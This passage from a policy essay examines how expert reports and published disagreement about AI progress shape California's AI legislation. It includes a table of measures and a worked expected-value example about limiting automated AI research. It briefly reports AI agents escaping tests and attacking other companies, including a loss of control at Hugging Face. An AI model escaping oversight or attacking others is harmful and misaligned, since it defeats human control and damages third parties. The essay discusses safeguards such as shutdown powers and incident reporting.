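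Even this does not show that the report caused the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, co-led the 2025 group and helped write the Carnegie report, so the group's work was not independent of that report. Others, including Anthropic, supported disclosure rules too. The experts may have had more influence on what kind of law Newsom would accept than on whether he signed one.

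A citation can be even weaker evidence of a report's influence. In May 2026, the Governor of California (2026) cited the same report in the preamble to an executive order on AI and jobs. The report is about safeguards for the most capable models, so it probably had little effect on what the order required agencies to do for workers.

Events seem to have mattered more than expert reports in September 2026, when Newsom ordered state agencies to draft stronger rules. The order included a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to public alarm, and describes AI agents that escaped from tests and attacked other companies. Newsom issued the order less than a week after Amodei's September essay, and said AI chief executives were "begging for regulation", according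 to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

Four experts then helped to work out the details by advising on a state report that Newsom released in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the report's recommendations, which include state safety standards, independent testing, an emergency power to shut down models, and a power to limit AI's role in developing its successors.

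The report's proposals are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act in January, according to Newsroom America. But Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Becerra did not mention the limit on self-improving AI when he welcomed the report. If the legislature adopts everything except that limit, the experts will mostly have influenced the details of measures that politicians already supported.

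The Safety Report has reached governments in other ways. Australia's industry department repeats the report's three possible paths for AI progress on its website and concludes that developers and policymakers need to manage the risks. Neither the department's page nor the report's own summary identifies which experts expect which path. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. An expert who works on both an assessment and a code can carry ideas from one to the other without citing anything, so citation counts can understate influence as well as overstate it.

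Shortly before the Global Dialogue in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded to the UN panel's preliminary report by urging governments to act swiftly, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. This shows that a political leader used the assessment, but not that any government changed its position.

There is no evidence in any of these cases that officials decided differently because they learned from a report who disagreed and why. The case for describing disagreement in assessments therefore depends more on how officials could use this information than on examples of them using it.

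### The evidence dilemma

Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early on thin evidence, but they may act too late if they wait for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe this evidence dilemma in a passage quoted by IISD, a research institute, and the UN panel describes it in similar terms.

Amodei says he faced the same choice. In 2023 and 2024 he thought AI might become dangerous but could not tell in what form, so a detailed law could easily have missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety tests and incidents. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules, but he feared that governments' first steps were already at least a year behind the technology.

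Stephen Casper and co-authors argued in 2025 that demands for evidence can be used to delay regulation. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems, so a company can oppose a rule because proof is lacking, even when only that company could provide it. Demanding proof of harm also works badly for a harm that has never happened before.

One reply is that governments can adopt policies that produce evidence, such as California's SB 53. The law gives companies and the public a way to report safety incidents, protects whistleblowers and has a state department recommend updates every year, according to the Governor of California (2025). Singer and colleagues think this can ease the dilemma because the state learns about the risks before it decides on stricter rules.

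But a law produces only the evidence that lawmakers thought to ask for. SB 53 required companies to report only incidents that met a high threshold, and a year later Newsom had to ask how to extend the law to losses of control such as the attack on Hugging Face.

A good account of expert disagreement could help avoid such gaps by listing the questions that divide experts and the data that would help answer them. For example, experts disagree about how quickly AI would improve once it did most AI research. The November report would require companies to disclose quarterly how they divide their computing power, including the share used for AI that does AI research. To help with the dispute about jobs, Newsom's May order asked for early warning signs of job losses and a public dashboard of AI's effects on each sector.

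### Which measures depend on which forecast

Officials can also use disagreement to sort policies. Some policies are sensible under every view because they help a lot if one forecast is right and have only minor downsides if another is. Some can wait until AI or the economy crosses a measurable threshold. Others make sense only to people who are fairly confident about the pace of progress.

| Measure | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Best approach |
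|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report any loss of control within 48 hours | Gives early warning | Reveals ordinary faults at low cost | Adopt now |
| Extra income support when job losses pass a set level | Starts quickly | May never start | Prepare now, start at the threshold |
| Limit on computing power for automated AI research | Gains time for safety work | Stays unused | Prepare now, start at the threshold |
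| A wait of 60–90 days before a new model helps to build its successors | Allows more testing | Delays useful products for little benefit | Adopt only if fast progress is likely enough |
| No binding rules until serious harm occurs | May leave too little time to react | Avoids unnecessary rules | Choose only if slow progress is very likely |

RAND researchers recommend something similar for US strategy as a whole. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, they think nobody knows which strategy is best, so the government should spend money now to keep its options open. The employees' letter also fits this approach, since it asks for tools that governments could use later.

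People's views on AI policy depend on whether they expect AI to be beneficial, as well as on how fast they expect it to progress. Casar's ban on superintelligent AI would do little harm if such AI is a century away, and the most harm if it is both near and beneficial. Two people who expect superintelligence by 2030 could therefore disagree completely about the ban.

### Two forecasters and one limit

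Suppose that a legislature is considering a limit on the computing power that companies use for automated AI research. Frances finds *AI 2027* convincing and sees a 50% chance that AI progress will soon accelerate dangerously. Noah prefers *AI as Normal Technology* and puts the chance at 5%. They agree, for the sake of this invented example, that the limit would cost $10 billion in delayed products. If progress does accelerate, a limit already in force would prevent $50 billion of harm. With p as the probability of acceleration, the expected benefit in billions of dollars is

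limit now = 50p − 10.

Frances expects a net gain of $15 billion from the limit, and Noah expects a net loss of $7.5 billion. The limit is worthwhile whenever p is above 20%, so they can agree on the policy without agreeing on p. The legislature only has to find out whether p is above or below 20%.

The legislature could instead give a regulator the power to impose the limit once AI does a set share of AI research. Suppose this costs $0.5 billion to prepare, and that the later limit prevents only $40 billion of harm. Suppose also that AI always crosses the threshold when progress is about to accelerate, but has a 5% chance of crossing it when progress is not. Then

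limit at the threshold = 40p − 10 × [p + 0.05 × (1 − p)] − 0.5.

Frances now expects a gain of $14.25 billion, almost as much as from an immediate limit. Noah expects a gain of about $0.5 billion. Both prefer this law to no law, although neither has changed their forecast.

The compromise works only if the warning comes early enough. If AI improves so quickly that the later limit prevents just $10 billion of harm, both Frances and Noah expect that limit to cost more than it saves, so Frances will want the limit immediately and Noah will want none. If an assessment included only the likelihood of acceleration, and not how much warning experts expect, the legislature would lack information it needs to choose between the two laws.

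California may already have little time to set such a threshold. Anthropic reported that the share of its research that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. If the share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would pass 50%, the trigger that Sarma and colleagues suggest, in January 2027, though this is a rough extrapolation from one company's measurement of itself. Wiblin points out that a law California passes in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028. Legislators could make it take effect immediately with a two-thirds majority, or about three months after a special session if they passed it in one.

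He also warns that companies might relabel their AI research to stay under a limit. A useful threshold therefore needs a legal definition of AI research and someone outside the company to check the figures.

### Disagreement as an excuse

Governments might use published disagreement as an excuse to do nothing, or choose the expert who supports what they already want. In the experiments described earlier, people trusted a scientist less when another expert disputed the claim. An official who opposes regulation could exploit this by quoting only the dissenter.

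But officials can do this without an assessment. Newsom chose the leaders of the 2025 expert group himself, including an opponent of the bill he had just vetoed. The group still warned of "potentially irreversible harms" and called for some regulation. Agreement does not force a government to act either. Several heads of leading AI companies supported Amodei's call to slow down, but President Donald Trump dismissed such calls as a "conspiracy".

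Expert disagreement about AI would enter politics even if assessments hid it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that competing interpretations of AI can turn into coalitions and policy demands. Officials would still hear the competing forecasts, often from people who present only their own.

Policymakers can most easily use "experts disagree" as an excuse when nobody says how many experts hold each view and which decisions depend on who is right. If an assessment reported that eight out of ten experts expected rapid progress, a minister who relied on the other two would have to explain why. If all ten supported incident reporting, their disagreement about the pace of progress would be no reason to delay introducing it.

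Governments could go further and state which forecast each decision assumes and what evidence would change it. California's technology department could do this when it recommends updates to SB 53 each year. For example, if the legislature rejected the limit on automated research because it expected slow progress, the department could specify how much of the research AI would have to be doing for legislators to vote again.
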